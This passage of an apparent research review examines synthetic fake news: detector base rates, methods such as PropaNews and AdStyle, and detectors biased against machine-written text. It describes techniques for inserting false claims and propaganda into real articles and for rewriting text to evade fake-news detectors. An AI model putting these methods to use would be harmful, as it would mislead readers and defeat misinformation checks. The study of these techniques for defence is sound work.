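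(0.92 × 0.02) / (0.92 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.98) ≈ 0.19, or 19%

Out of 10,000 articles, 200 are machine-written, and the detector flags 184 of them. It also flags 784 of the 9,800 human-written articles. About four in five flags are therefore wrong, and a platform that removed every flagged article would mostly remove human-written ones.

The table compares this with two examples based on more recent results. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged 0.01% of human texts in the main test by Desai and colleagues. It also flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram had labelled as human. Some of the flagged articles may have been machine-written, so the true error rate may be lower than 0.5%.

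| Hypothetical detector | Machine articles caught, out of 200 | Human articles flagged, out of 9,800 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% sensitivity, 8% false alarms | 184 | 784 | 19% |
| 97% sensitivity, 0.5% false alarms | 194 | 49 | 80% |
| 97% sensitivity, 0.01% false alarms | 194 | 1 | 99% |

Cutting false alarms matters far more here than catching a few more machine-written articles. The first detector's flags would also be right more often if machine-written news were more common. At 9.1%, the share that Pangram found in American newspapers, 54% of them would be right. Grover's 92% accuracy was impressive as a research result, but it was never high enough for a platform to act on the flags automatically.

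### Detectors as a training signal

People can also use a detector to improve a generator. Mosallanezhad, Shu and Liu (2020), in *Topic-Preserving Synthetic News Generation*, built a system that steers GPT-2 towards a given news topic. They trained it with rewards for staying on topic, resembling real news, and producing text that a fake-news classifier rated as unlikely to be fake. They wanted realistic synthetic news so they could study how it differs from real news. Someone spreading fake news could use the same idea to evade detectors.

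Sharing a detector can help attackers as well as defenders, and keeping it private protects it only partly. Stiff and Johansson changed a few words in generated reviews until the reviews fooled OpenAI's detector, then tested the same reviews on a related detector that they had not used to choose the changes. The second detector's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 48.7%. A platform is probably still safer with a private detector that it retrains regularly.

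### Machine-written is not the same as false

A few researchers have tried to distinguish false news from true news when a machine wrote both. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIFE, a method that looks for signs that a model was following an instruction to deceive.

LIFE first removes each sentence of an article in turn to find the ten that most affect a BERT classifier's prediction. It then instructs a second model, LLaMA2-7B, to rewrite the news as fake, and records the probability this model assigns to each token of the original sentences. These probabilities tend to be higher for fake articles, presumably because their text is closer to what a model writes under such an instruction. A final classifier learns to distinguish fake articles from real ones using these probabilities.

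On 8,253 articles based on the GossipCop collection of celebrity news, LIFE reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for the best alternative. Its advantage was less clear elsewhere. On 229 political articles, it scored 90.0% against 88.3%, but only a fifth of them were in the test set, so the difference is less than one article. On a mixture of human-written and machine-written news, it scored 89.0% against 87.9%.

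LIFE also scored between 91.6% and 94.8% on articles from three other generators. The researchers appear to have trained and tested it separately on each generator's articles, so the results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar generator, although the researchers describe them as generalisation. Even the newest generators, GPT-4 and LLaMA2, were several years old.

Even LIFE does not check whether a claim is true. If a user gives a model a false story and asks for a neutral news report, the model has no instruction to deceive, so the article may lack the pattern that LIFE detects. The same applies when a model makes up a detail by accident.

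The other detectors aren't designed to judge truth. In the Grover experiments, "neural fake news" meant any article generated by Grover. Grover generated these articles from the headlines and other details of ordinary news stories, and nobody checked which of their claims were false. The detection test also contained no human-written propaganda. A detector trained on such labels may label true news as fake if a machine helped write it.

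## Synthetic fake news as training data for spotting human-written fake news

Recognising machine-written text does not help a platform find false stories that people wrote. The third premise of the offset argument holds for those stories only if training on synthetic fakes makes a detector better at spotting human-written ones. In most tests on human-written news labelled by fact-checkers, adding synthetic news to the training data has improved results by a few points, and in one experiment too much of it ruined the detector.

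### How PropaNews imitates human fake news

Generators such as Grover write whole articles, so almost anything in the result may be false. People who write fake news often put one or two false claims into an otherwise accurate report. About a third of the articles that Huang and McKeown examined also used propaganda techniques. They built PropaNews to reproduce both habits, starting from a collection of 4,535 articles about 17 major news events, from outlets such as the New York Times and the Guardian. The method has five steps:

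1. A summarisation model scores every sentence by how likely it is to belong in a summary, and the program removes the top one.
2. BART, a language model that can fill gaps, writes a replacement. It reads the text on both sides of the gap, so the new sentence fits what comes after it as well as what comes before.
3. Another model estimates whether the original sentence implies the new one. If it does, the new sentence is probably true, and the program discards it.
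4. The program adds a propaganda technique to some of the articles.
5. Crowd workers look for evidence on the generated sentences, and the researchers keep only those that the workers judge inaccurate.

Step 3 is necessary because BART sometimes writes a vaguer version of the sentence it is replacing. The researchers also trained BART to avoid this. For each gap, BART produces one sentence by random sampling, y′, and a second by always choosing the most probable token, y″. If E(y) is the estimated probability that the original sentence implies y, the training adds this term to BART's usual loss:

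−(E(y″) − E(y′)) × log P(y′)

Suppose the original sentence implies y″ with a probability of 0.6 and y′ with a probability of 0.1. The term in brackets is then 0.5, and reducing the loss makes y′ more likely. If the two probabilities are swapped, y′ becomes less likely. This training reduced the share of replacements implied by the original sentence, from 7.8% to 3.2%. But a replacement that the original doesn't imply can still be true, so the crowd workers' checks remain important.

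For the propaganda, Huang and McKeown chose two common techniques. "Loaded language" adds an emotive word, so that "clashes" in Cairo become "deadly clashes". An "appeal to authority" invents a quotation from an expert or someone named in the article, such as a statement by Egypt's president giving the number of dead and injured. At first, every invented quotation contained much the same phrase, "confirmed that", which would have given detectors an easy shortcut, so the researchers varied the verb and the word order.

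The workers had to mark a sentence inaccurate if they found nothing to support it, and a quotation inaccurate unless the person had said exactly those words. Some of the "false" sentences may therefore be true but unreported. Individual workers matched the majority verdict about 80% of the time. Half of the 2,256 articles in the final dataset are fake. Of the fake articles, 30% appeal to authority, 30% use loaded language and 40% contain the false statement with neither technique.

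Other crowd workers rated the plausibility of 100 PropaNews articles and 100 Grover articles on a scale of 1 to 3. The PropaNews articles averaged 2.25 and the Grover articles 2.15. Because the difference is small, any advantage PropaNews has as training data probably comes from its resemblance to human-written fake news and its more reliable labels, not from being much more plausible.

### What the gains amount to

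Huang and McKeown trained two detectors, RoBERTa and a version of Grover, on PropaNews and on synthetic news that three earlier generators made from the same true articles. They then tested the detectors on human-written articles collected from the fact-checking websites PolitiFact (369 fake and 517 real) and Snopes (280 fake and 430 real). The table gives the AUC in per cent, averaged over four training runs.

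| Training data | PolitiFact, RoBERTa | PolitiFact, Grover | Snopes, RoBERTa | Snopes, Grover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival synthetic set | 57.65 | 52.77 | 48.42 | 50.47 |
| PropaNews without human checks | 60.39 | 55.23 | 51.52 | 52.39 |
| PropaNews without propaganda | 61.83 | 52.82 | 52.77 | 50.93 |
| PropaNews | 65.34 | 60.43 | 53.03 | 54.09 |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 3.62 to 7.69 points of F1, but those figures match differences in AUC. The AUC difference is 3.62 for Grover on Snopes (54.09 − 50.47) and 7.69 for RoBERTa on PolitiFact (65.34 − 57.65).

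An AUC of 65% is better than the 50% that guessing would give, but still weak. On Snopes, both detectors did barely better than guessing even when trained on PropaNews, and RoBERTa did slightly worse than guessing when trained on the best rival dataset.

The table compares PropaNews only with other synthetic training data, so the gains show that it is better than other machine-made fakes. The researchers did not test whether adding it to human-written examples improves a detector.

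The comparison also favours PropaNews because nobody had checked the other datasets by hand. Without human checks, PropaNews led by only 1.9 to 3.1 points, and the checks added 1.5 to 5.2 points. Much of its advantage therefore came from the kind of manual work that synthetic data is meant to replace, although checking one sentence takes much less time than checking every claim in an article.

Propaganda helped too, but unevenly. Removing both techniques lowered the Grover detector's score by 7.6 points on PolitiFact, but RoBERTa's by only 0.3 on Snopes. Scores varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 2.8 to 6.2 points for the full dataset, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

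More synthetic data did not make up for the shortfall. When the researchers enlarged the unchecked version of PropaNews, RoBERTa's score on PolitiFact rose only until the dataset was about five times its original size. The score remained clearly below that of a RoBERTa detector trained on only 710 human-written Snopes articles. The comparison is fair because neither detector was trained on PolitiFact articles.

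In *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, Park, Han and colleagues (2024) used 774 articles from the same PolitiFact collection. An ordinary detector trained on 80% of them reached an AUC of 93.6% on the rest. With a tenth of that training data, roughly 60 articles, it still reached 73.9%, compared with 65.3% for RoBERTa trained on 1,256 PropaNews articles. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because articles from one collection share topics and sources that a detector can exploit. Even so, a few dozen labelled human-written articles seem more useful for training than a thousand synthetic ones.

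Many of RoBERTa's remaining errors came from a lack of factual knowledge. Huang and McKeown attributed about 48% of them to events too recent for the model's training data to cover, and about 30% to missing stable facts that anyone could look up. One article falsely stated that US immigration authorities had to fill 34,000 detention beds every day, when the law required them only to have that many available. Avoiding most of the other errors would have required comparing several documents. RoBERTa correctly identified 69.0% of the fake articles published before 2019 but only 51.9% of those published later. Training on new synthetic articles could make a detector familiar with new topics, but it would not supply the facts needed to check claims like the one about detention beds.

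### When synthetic news made a detector worse

*Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification* tested a different way of making fakes. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, extracts an article's main facts into a table, changes one, and rewrites the article to match. This is meant to change the fact wherever it appears, so that the new article does not contradict itself.

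The researchers produced 338 synthetic articles and 481 synthetic tweets from about 700 articles on COVID-19 vaccination and 700 tweets. The model often made mistakes. In one article, Greta Thunberg recommends a tea break with a product called "StressFreeTea" instead of asking climate activists to protest online, but she still asks people to stay home. In another, a map of coronavirus cases in Illinois becomes a map of "confirmed non-cases", with data from the tax collector. Few people who write fake news to deceive would publish either story.

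For the detection experiments, the researchers combined the synthetic articles with about 2,500 human-written real and fake ones. They varied the share of synthetic examples in the training data and tested the detectors on two sets, one with both synthetic and human-written fakes and one with only human-written fakes. The table shows the F1 scores, multiplied by 100. The first detector is a simple classifier whose input features are meant to capture factual inconsistencies, and the second is BERT.

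| Synthetic share of training data | Simple classifier, mixed test | BERT, human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.9 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 56.1 | 78.9 |
| 20% | not reported | 73.4 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 61.0 | 43.2 |
| 70% | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| 90% | 69.5 | 43.2 |

The simple classifier gained 16.6 points on the mixed test, which the paper reports as a 16.6% improvement. This is the most favourable result, but it is an exception. Five standard classifiers with ordinary text features all did worse on mixed data after training with synthetic articles, by 1.1 to 15.7 points.

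When synthetic articles made up 10% of the training data, BERT's score on human-written fake news rose by 1.1 points, but at 30% it fell by 34.6 points. The paper's table lists that loss as 0.444, which is the relative decrease, although it lists the gain in absolute terms. Across the standard classifiers, adding synthetic data lowered F1 on human-written news by 7.1% on average. The researchers conclude that the detectors learned patterns specific to the synthetic articles.

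That is probably right, but the experiment may exaggerate the harm. BERT scored exactly 43.2 three times, which suggests that its training had failed and it was giving every article the same label. It may also have done badly partly because it had lost most of its human-written examples. With only 338 synthetic articles available, a 90% share allows fewer than 40 others, unless the researchers used some articles more than once. A cleaner test would keep all the human-written examples and add increasing numbers of synthetic ones.

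### Choosing which fakes to use

Bu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Fake News Video Detection via LLM-Driven Creative Process Simulation*, kept their human-made examples and chose which synthetic ones to add based on the detector's weaknesses. Their system, AgentAug, makes short fake news videos like those people post on TikTok. It cuts existing news videos into clips rather than generating footage, and language models then combine them in four ways: inventing a story for a real clip, finding clips to illustrate a text, changing the facts in a caption, or replacing some of the footage. This produced 3,278 fakes from a Chinese dataset and 2,592 from an English one.

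Selection starts with a detector trained on human-made videos. The program finds the validation videos about which the detector is least certain, and measures uncertainty by the entropy of its prediction. If p is the probability that the detector assigns to "fake", the entropy is:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This uncertainty is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when the detector is sure either way. The program then retrieves synthetic videos that resemble the uncertain ones, adds them to the training data and retrains the detector. If the detector improves on the uncertain videos, the program keeps the new examples. The researchers repeat the process on five different splits of the data and keep the examples that the program selected in at least three.

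The test videos were all human-made and more recent than the training videos, which makes this one of the better tests of the third premise. The table shows the change in F1, in points, for four detectors.

| Detector | Chinese, selected fakes | Chinese, random fakes | English, selected fakes | English, random fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVD | +1.4 | −2.1 | +1.1 | −4.5 |
| FANVM | +2.5 | −0.3 | +3.8 | −3.4 |
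| SVFEND | +2.4 | +1.4 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| SVRPM | +1.8 | −1.8 | +1.2 | −2.1 |

With selected fakes, every detector improved on both datasets, by 2.1 points on average. The same number of randomly chosen fakes from the same pool lowered the score in six of the eight cases. The individual gains are small, since one point on the English test set is about three videos, but improvement in all eight cases is unlikely to be due to chance.

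MMVD had the lowest starting score and gained least on both datasets, which does not really support Bu and colleagues' suggestion that weaker detectors benefit most. Generated text did contribute to the improvement. When the researchers left out the fakes in which a model had invented a story for a real clip, SVFEND's score fell by about two points on each dataset.

Other researchers have filtered synthetic fakes before training. Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection*, had LLaVA, a model that handles both images and text, write false captions for news photographs. They first tested different instructions by asking the same model to detect the captions each one produced. It detected about 80% of the captions produced by a blunt request for misinformation, which suggested that they were too crude. The captions it missed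 were often accurate descriptions of the photograph. The researchers chose four instructions whose captions fell between these extremes.

They also discarded captions that were much longer than the originals, because LLaVA tended to add words without adding anything false. The two detectors did best on real miscaptioned photographs when captions could be at most ten characters longer than the originals, although this limit left only 28% of the data. On synthetic test captions, they scored highest with no filter at all. Across versions of the training data, accuracy on synthetic captions had a slight negative correlation with accuracy on real ones (−0.29 for one detector and −0.17 for the other). The correlations are weak, but they give no reason to expect a detector that scores well on synthetic fakes to do well on human ones.

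Training the best detector on the new captions gave 66.0% accuracy on real cases, where guessing would give 50%. Training on two older, larger synthetic datasets gave 61.2% and 59.8%. In one of the older datasets, a program had swapped names in the captions, sometimes absurdly, as when it moved the Indian parliament to Bangladesh. The advantage of the new captions may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the real test cases to choose which of their four sets of captions to continue with.

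Synthetic training examples can also be chosen for their similarity to real cases. *Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Learning from Synthetic Data with Multimodal LLMs* (2024) describes picking the synthetic pairs of images and claims that most resemble a small, unlabelled sample of real ones. Training on these pairs raised the macro-F1 of a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA from 41.0 to 66.7 on social media posts and from 33.7 to 48.9 on claims from Snopes, though the final Snopes score was still only about the level of guessing.

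In the same experiments, human-written data did not always transfer either. Training a larger LLaVA on fact-checked social media posts improved its performance on the Snopes claims, but training it on the Snopes claims made it worse on the posts. Some of the difficulty with synthetic fakes therefore comes from the usual problem of training a detector on one collection of news and applying it to another.

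### Rewriting human-written news

A generator can also produce training data without inventing false claims. Park and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rewrite news that fact-checkers had already labelled in different styles. The claims stay the same, so the original labels should still apply and nobody has to fact-check the new text. Rewriting both real and fake articles makes style a less reliable clue to the label. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that detectors readily use style, sentiment and topic as shortcuts, and that their accuracy can collapse when the link between those features and the label changes.

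The AdStyle method looks for writing styles that confuse the current detector. In each of ten rounds, GPT-3.5 receives earlier rewriting instructions with their scores and generates 30 new ones. The score is |0.5 − AUC|, where lower is better, so the best instructions make the detector no better than chance. An instruction that pushes the AUC far below 0.5 scores badly, because reversing the detector's answers probably means that the rewriting has changed the content. The program then picks three instructions that score well, preserve the meaning and differ from each other. One of them asked for an "absurdly exaggerated tone with a hint of horror".

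Park and colleagues tested the detector on the original human-written articles and on versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in the style of CNN, the New York Times, the Sun or the National Enquirer. AdStyle raised the average AUC from 85.5% to 94.0% on the rewritten PolitiFact articles, but only from 93.6% to 94.6% on the originals, in a test of about 155 articles. AdStyle therefore mainly protects against people who use a language model to disguise fake news, and there is only slight evidence that it improves the detection of ordinary human-written articles.

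AdStyle also helped when Google's Gemini Pro, rather than GPT-3.5, rewrote the test articles to disguise them, raising the AUC from 83.1% to 91.2%. It was most useful when labelled news was scarce. With a tenth of the training data, it raised the AUC on PolitiFact articles rewritten by GPT-3.5 from 61.1% to 78.3%.

In *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*, Tian, Ho and Chen (2025) make a generator and a detector compete. The generator rewrites a human-written fake story to make it more believable. In the detector, some copies of a language model argue that the story is true, others argue that it is false, and another copy judges the debate. After each debate, a model describes the flaws that the debaters found and revises the generator's instructions. If the judge wrongly decides that the story is true, the program tells the debaters on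 the "false" side which strategy the generator used. Only the written instructions change, so the detector isn't trained on the synthetic stories in the usual sense.

After one round, the detector caught 21.7% of the rewritten Chinese posts, up from 16.5%, and 53.4% of the rewritten English celebrity stories, up from 44.9%. The researchers report these gains as 7.3 and 7.7 points of F1. Both test sets consisted only of fakes that the generator had rewritten, so the results don't measure how well the detector spots the original human-written stories. A detector that had simply become more likely to label any text fake would also have scored higher.

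In this experiment, the same process that slightly improved a detector also produced a much better tool for deception, which is the opposite of what would support the offset argument. The generator's rewriting lowered the F1 of five existing systems on fake stories by an average of 53% in Chinese and 34% in English. Human evaluators' F1 on the celebrity stories fell from 61.5 to 21.4. Tian and colleagues share their code only with researchers whose identity they have verified.

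### Why some synthetic fakes help

The clearest gains on human-made fakes came when researchers added synthetic examples to a sizeable labelled collection and checked them against it. AgentAug started with well over a thousand human-made videos in each language and rejected synthetic ones that did not help. Detectors trained only on synthetic news or captions did better than chance in some tests, but remained weak. Synthetic fakes are therefore less useful when labelled human fakes are scarce, which is when developers most need them. A platform facing a new kind of fake news would still need to collect and check some real examples, if only to find out which synthetic ones help.

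The source of the label also matters. If a model rewrites an article that fact-checkers have already judged, the new version can keep the original's label. But a claim that the model invents may be true, obviously absurd or inconsistent with the rest of the article. PropaNews improved markedly when people removed the true claims.

Most of these experiments used generators that are now old and fairly weak, including BART, GPT-3.5 and small versions of Llama and LLaVA. A current model would make fewer blunders like the tea break, so its fakes might transfer better. However, *Angry but Accurate* (2026) notes that commercial models often refuse to write fake news, which reduces the amount and variety of training data. Papadopoulos and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4o Mini. *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification* adds that refusals are most common on subjects where misinformation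 does the most harm, such as vaccination.

Developers can avoid many refusals by running a model whose weights are public. *BharatGather* (2026), a dataset about public events in India, contains 3,595 synthetic records that its creators made with one such model, Qwen3-32B. They took articles from fact-checking sites and had the model write two new versions of each, one with the same facts and one false. Machine-written text therefore appears under both the true and false labels, so a detector cannot tell which records are false just by recognising that a machine wrote them.

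## Detectors that learn who wrote a text instead of whether it is true

In most collections of synthetic fake news, all the machine-written text is fake. A detector trained on such a collection can score well by recognising machine style, which has nothing to do with truth. Suppose the training set contains 200 true articles by people, 100 fake articles by people and 100 fake articles by a model. The rule "machine-written means fake, and everything else is true" labels 300 of the 400 correctly, or 75%. The rule is also easy to learn, because a model's style runs through the whole article, while the false claim may take up one sentence.

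Grover's detector was trained to tell whether a person or a model wrote an article. A fake-news detector that learns to do this by accident will miss fake news written by people and flag true news written or edited with a model's help. Detectors trained on PropaNews are less likely to learn this shortcut because most of each fake article is human-written, but they could still learn it because only the fake articles contain generated sentences.

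### Fakes by people and fakes by ChatGPT

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, were the first to clearly demonstrate both mistakes. They started with human-written true and fake articles from two collections, GossipCop for celebrity news and PolitiFact for political news. They then had ChatGPT write a new fake article on the subject of each human-written fake. The enlarged collections are GossipCop++, with 4,084 human-written fakes and 4,084 by ChatGPT, and PolitiFact++, with 97 of each.

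The researchers tried to avoid giving the new fakes an obvious machine format. They measured how closely their collection of fakes resembled a collection of human-written ones, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match. Their fakes scored about 72%, while fakes generated from a one-line request scored 1% to 3%.

The researchers trained ten detectors, a large and a smaller "base" version of each of five language models, on both kinds of fake news and on true news written by people. They seem to have taken the training articles only from GossipCop++, since they tested the detectors on every fake article in PolitiFact++. They also had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles to see whether the detectors would still classify them as true. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the ten detectors.

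| Kind of article | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ |
|---|---|---|
| Fake, by ChatGPT | 97.9% to 99.9% | 99.0% to 100% |
| Fake, by a person | 56.4% to 78.0% | 29.9% to 68.0% |
| True, by a person | 80.2% to 93.0% | 30.4% to 90.7% |
| True, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 24.2% to 58.0% | 25.8% to 59.8% |

The detectors caught nearly all the machine-written fakes, but they labelled between 42% and 76% of the paraphrased true celebrity news as fake. In the main tests, half the articles were true news written by people, a quarter were fakes written by people, and a quarter were fakes written by machines. A detector that labelled only the machine-written articles as fake would therefore have scored 75% overall. On PolitiFact++, seven of the ten detectors scored lower than that.

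A single score can hide the problem. On GossipCop++, ALBERT-Large caught 98.53% of machine-written fakes and 56.43% of human-written ones. If m is the machine-written share of all fakes, its recall is:

98.53 × m + 56.43 × (1 − m)

When machine-written and human-written fakes are equally common, as in the test, the detector's recall is 77.48%. If machines wrote one fake in ten, recall drops to 60.6%. If people wrote all the fakes, it drops to 56.43%, and with equal numbers of true and fake articles, F1 would fall from 84 to about 69 without any change to the detector.

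Su and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring features such as punctuation, word length and emotional language. Most of these differed significantly between human-written and machine-written fakes. The team then trained a simple classifier on all the features, and again on only those that did not differ. Accuracy on machine-written celebrity fakes fell from 95.8% to 86.5%, while accuracy on human-written ones rose from 47.3% to 53.9%. The first version had evidently relied partly on signs of authorship. But the second wrongly flagged more true news, and its overall accuracy fell from 74.3% to 70.9%, so discarding those features is a poor remedy.

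### How the training mix changes the mistakes

Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, retrained the same ten kinds of detector on different mixtures of human-written and machine-written news. The true news in training was all human-written, half human-written and half paraphrased by ChatGPT, or all paraphrased. In each case, they varied the machine-written share of the fake news from none to all. The table gives RoBERTa-Large's accuracy on GossipCop++ for some of the mixtures.

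| True news in training | Machine share of fakes in training | True, by a person | True, paraphrased | Fake, by a person | Fake, by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human-written | 0% | 83.71% | 79.93% | 77.85% | 85.43% |
| All human-written | 50% | 80.65% | 19.46% | 75.40% | 99.76% |
| All human-written | 100% | 97.55% | 19.83% | 12.12% | 99.76% |
| Half paraphrased | 0% | 75.93% | 97.18% | 79.93% | 20.44% |
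| Half paraphrased | 50% | 66.63% | 86.78% | 83.97% | 99.27% |
| Half paraphrased | 100% | 95.22% | 79.68% | 26.19% | 99.63% |
| All paraphrased | 0% | 29.03% | 94.74% | 92.17% | 4.41% |
| All paraphrased | 100% | 85.36% | 85.68% | 43.70% | 99.51% |

The detector trained only on human-written news did nearly as well on machine-written news, and it did better on machine-written fakes than on human-written ones. But a detector trained only on ChatGPT's text caught less than half of the human-written fakes. When all the fakes in the training data were machine-written and half the true news was paraphrased, RoBERTa-Large, the best of the ten detectors, caught 26.19% of human-written fakes, and ALBERT-Large caught 1.96%.

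When all the true news in the training data came from ChatGPT and all the fake news came from people, the detector learned to treat machine authorship as a sign of truth. It classified almost every machine-written fake as true, and 71% of true news written by people as fake.

The first two rows show that adding synthetic fakes to the training data of a detector that worked reasonably well raised its accuracy on machine-written fakes by 14 points. But its accuracy on paraphrased true news fell by 60 points, and its results on human-written news got slightly worse. The supposed bias against machine text therefore comes mostly from the training mix, as Su and colleagues partly acknowledged in the first paper. This is a serious problem for the offset argument, because simply adding a generator's fakes to the training data may create that bias.

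Su, Cardie and Nakov recommend training only on human-written news when the detector will face similar news and nobody knows how much of it is machine-written. If developers include machine-written news, the researchers advise keeping its share of the training data below the share expected in use. When the detector will face unfamiliar kinds of news, they advise adding some machine-written articles, both true and fake.

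The evidence for that last recommendation is mixed. In tests on political news, mixed training usually reduced the loss of accuracy. But after mixed training RoBERTa-Large accepted only 22% of the true political articles written by people, compared with 31% after human-only training, and the other four large detectors also did worse on these articles. Mixed training helped RoBERTa-Large with the other three kinds of article, so the advice makes sense only for a platform that can tolerate many more false alarms. Length may have contributed to the poor results, since the true political articles were about ten times as long as the human-written fakes, while in the celebrity news the two were similar in length.

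### Adding true news in a machine's style

The obvious remedy is to put machine-written text under both the "true" and "fake" labels, as *BharatGather* does. Su and colleagues added ChatGPT paraphrases of true articles to the training data. Two of the researchers first compared 200 originals with their paraphrases and rated the two versions about equally readable and believable.

The detectors raised far fewer false alarms on paraphrased true news. On GossipCop++, the ten detectors now accepted between 89.5% and 95.1% of it as true, and they caught 5.9 to 13.2 percentage points more of the human-written fakes. On PolitiFact++, nine of the ten caught more human-written fakes and one caught slightly fewer.

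Su and colleagues concluded that the remedy makes detectors better at judging both human-written and machine-written news. But they did not report how the retrained detectors did on true news written by people. That result matters because a detector that labels more articles as fake, whether or not they are, will also catch more fakes.

In the follow-up, half the fakes are machine-written in both the second and fifth rows of the table, but only the fifth row includes paraphrased true news. RoBERTa-Large caught more human-written fakes in the fifth row (84.0%, against 75.4% in the second) but accepted much less human-written true news (66.6% against 80.7%). All ten detectors lost accuracy on human-written true news, by 7 to 14 points. The average of a detector's accuracy on human-written true news and its accuracy on human-written fakes never rose by more than 0.3 points.

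The changing mix of training articles probably explains this. In the second row, people wrote all the true articles and half the fakes, so two-thirds of the human-written training articles were true. Replacing half the true articles with paraphrases reduced this to one half, so human authorship became a weaker sign that an article was true. The original remedy added paraphrases and may have kept all the human-written true articles, in which case it could do less harm. Even so, good evidence supports the remedy only as a way to reduce false alarms on machine-assisted news. It has not clearly made detectors better at telling true human-written articles from false ones.

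### Why later tests disagree

Authorship is one of many shortcuts a detector can learn. Wan and colleagues tested seven detectors on 16 datasets by having a language model rewrite articles in contrasting ways, such as in a formal and an informal tone. They paired each tone with one label in training, then swapped the pairs in the test. The average accuracy of a DeBERTa detector fell from 80.2% to 6.7%, so far below 50% that its labels must have matched the tone almost every time. Accuracy fell nearly as far, to 11.2%, with general rewriting that used no particular tone.

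These conditions are much harsher than ordinary use, where tone would rarely match the label so closely. But a collection in which every machine-written article is fake comes close to them for part of its contents. Wan and colleagues also tried to remove the cue by having a model paraphrase all the articles again before training and testing. This raised DeBERTa's score in the tone test to 52.5%, about the level of guessing.

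Two language models that judged whether a text was true, without any training on these datasets, were almost unaffected by the swap, but they had scored only 53.9% and 58.8% before it. The trained detectors also did little better than guessing on two sets of short statements, where the false versions only gave the wrong answer to a factual question and so left few differences in style to exploit.

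Das and Dodge (2025) concluded in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* that language models make fake news harder to detect, which seems to be the opposite of what Su and colleagues concluded. They had three models paraphrase true and false texts about COVID-19, then tested 17 detectors on the originals and the paraphrases. Every detector did worse on the paraphrases. BERT's F1 fell from 93.0 on the originals to 92.2 on GPT's versions, 90.2 on Llama's and 87.7 on those of Pegasus, an older paraphrasing model. No detector lost more than about 7 points.

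A second dataset contains short statements by politicians, each given one of six truth ratings. On this dataset, some detectors did better on paraphrases and others did worse. None scored above 28, so these results are weak evidence about how detectors that work would behave.

Das and Dodge suggest that paraphrasing can change a text's sentiment. In one example, BERT correctly labelled a false text full of negative words as fake, but labelled a more positive paraphrase as real. However, only about 7% of GPT's COVID-19 paraphrases changed sentiment greatly, and the researchers did not test whether these changes caused the errors. Pegasus also preserved meaning much less well than the other two paraphrasers, so lost or altered content may explain some of its larger effect.

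The two findings are compatible because the experiments gave detectors different clues. In the first experiment by Su and colleagues, machine-written text in training was always fake, so detectors could identify fakes by their machine style. Das and Dodge paraphrased both true and false texts, so authorship did not indicate whether a text was true, and the paraphrasing removed some of the wording that the detectors relied on. The fakes also differed because ChatGPT wrote new articles for Su and colleagues, while Das and Dodge's paraphrases were meant to keep each original claim.

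Which kind of fake is harder to spot also depends on the detector, so a test of only one detector could support either conclusion. After training on human-written news alone, RoBERTa-Large caught more of ChatGPT's fakes than of people's, but the base version of ALBERT caught only 57.7% of ChatGPT's and 67.2% of people's.

Subject matter may also play a part, since most of Su and colleagues' evidence is about celebrity news. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes style as a plausible but not yet sufficient explanation for why language models reject some true entertainment news. It also cites earlier work in which style distinguished extremely partisan news from mainstream news fairly well (F1 of 0.78) but identified fake news poorly (F1 of 0.46).

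More recent general-purpose models seem to depend less on machine style. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang and colleagues used only machine-written stories, so a detector that flagged machine style would have caught every type about equally often. GPT-5.1 caught about 88% of the stories that expanded a false statement, but only around half of those that slightly misrepresented a fact. The older GPT-4o caught 29% of the first type and less than 2% of the second. GPT-4o mainly erred by accepting machine-written falsehoods, the opposite of what Su and colleagues found in their trained detectors.

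Wang and colleagues also examined summaries of the reasoning of Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model. When it was right, the most common reasons were factual inconsistencies and wrong names or other entities. Adding true facts to a fake story made it harder to detect than adding invented authorities did, probably because an invented source gives the model another falsehood to detect. These results suggest that the models judged content, at least in part, though the test did not measure how often they flagged true news as fake.

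### False alarms on honest writers

The shortcut did less harm when few honest writers used language models. In the audit of American newspapers by Russell and colleagues, 8% of English-language articles and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish, showed signs of AI use. The share was 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. False alarms on AI-assisted news would therefore most affect smaller newspapers and those that serve readers in other languages.

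The size of the effect depends on how developers train the detector. The table applies RoBERTa-Large's error rates on celebrity news, taken from the follow-up study, to two hypothetical newspapers that publish only true articles. Machines write 8% of the articles in one newspaper and 31% in the other.

| Training data | Articles flagged, 8% machine-written | Articles flagged, 31% machine-written |
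|---|---|---|
| Human-written true and fake news | 17% | 17% |
| The same, with half the fakes by ChatGPT | 24% | 38% |
| The same, with half the true news also paraphrased | 32% | 27% |

Adding machine-written fakes to the training data more than doubles the false alarms at the second newspaper. Adding paraphrased true news reduces them there but increases them at the first newspaper, whose articles are mostly written by people. The exact percentages would differ for other news and newer detectors, but the example shows that the remedy can shift false alarms from one group of honest writers to another.

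Russell and colleagues found hallucinated claims in 41% of the articles that Pangram labelled as AI-generated, so some suspicion of such articles is reasonable. But a fake-news label implies deceit as well as error and could do lasting damage to a small newspaper's reputation.

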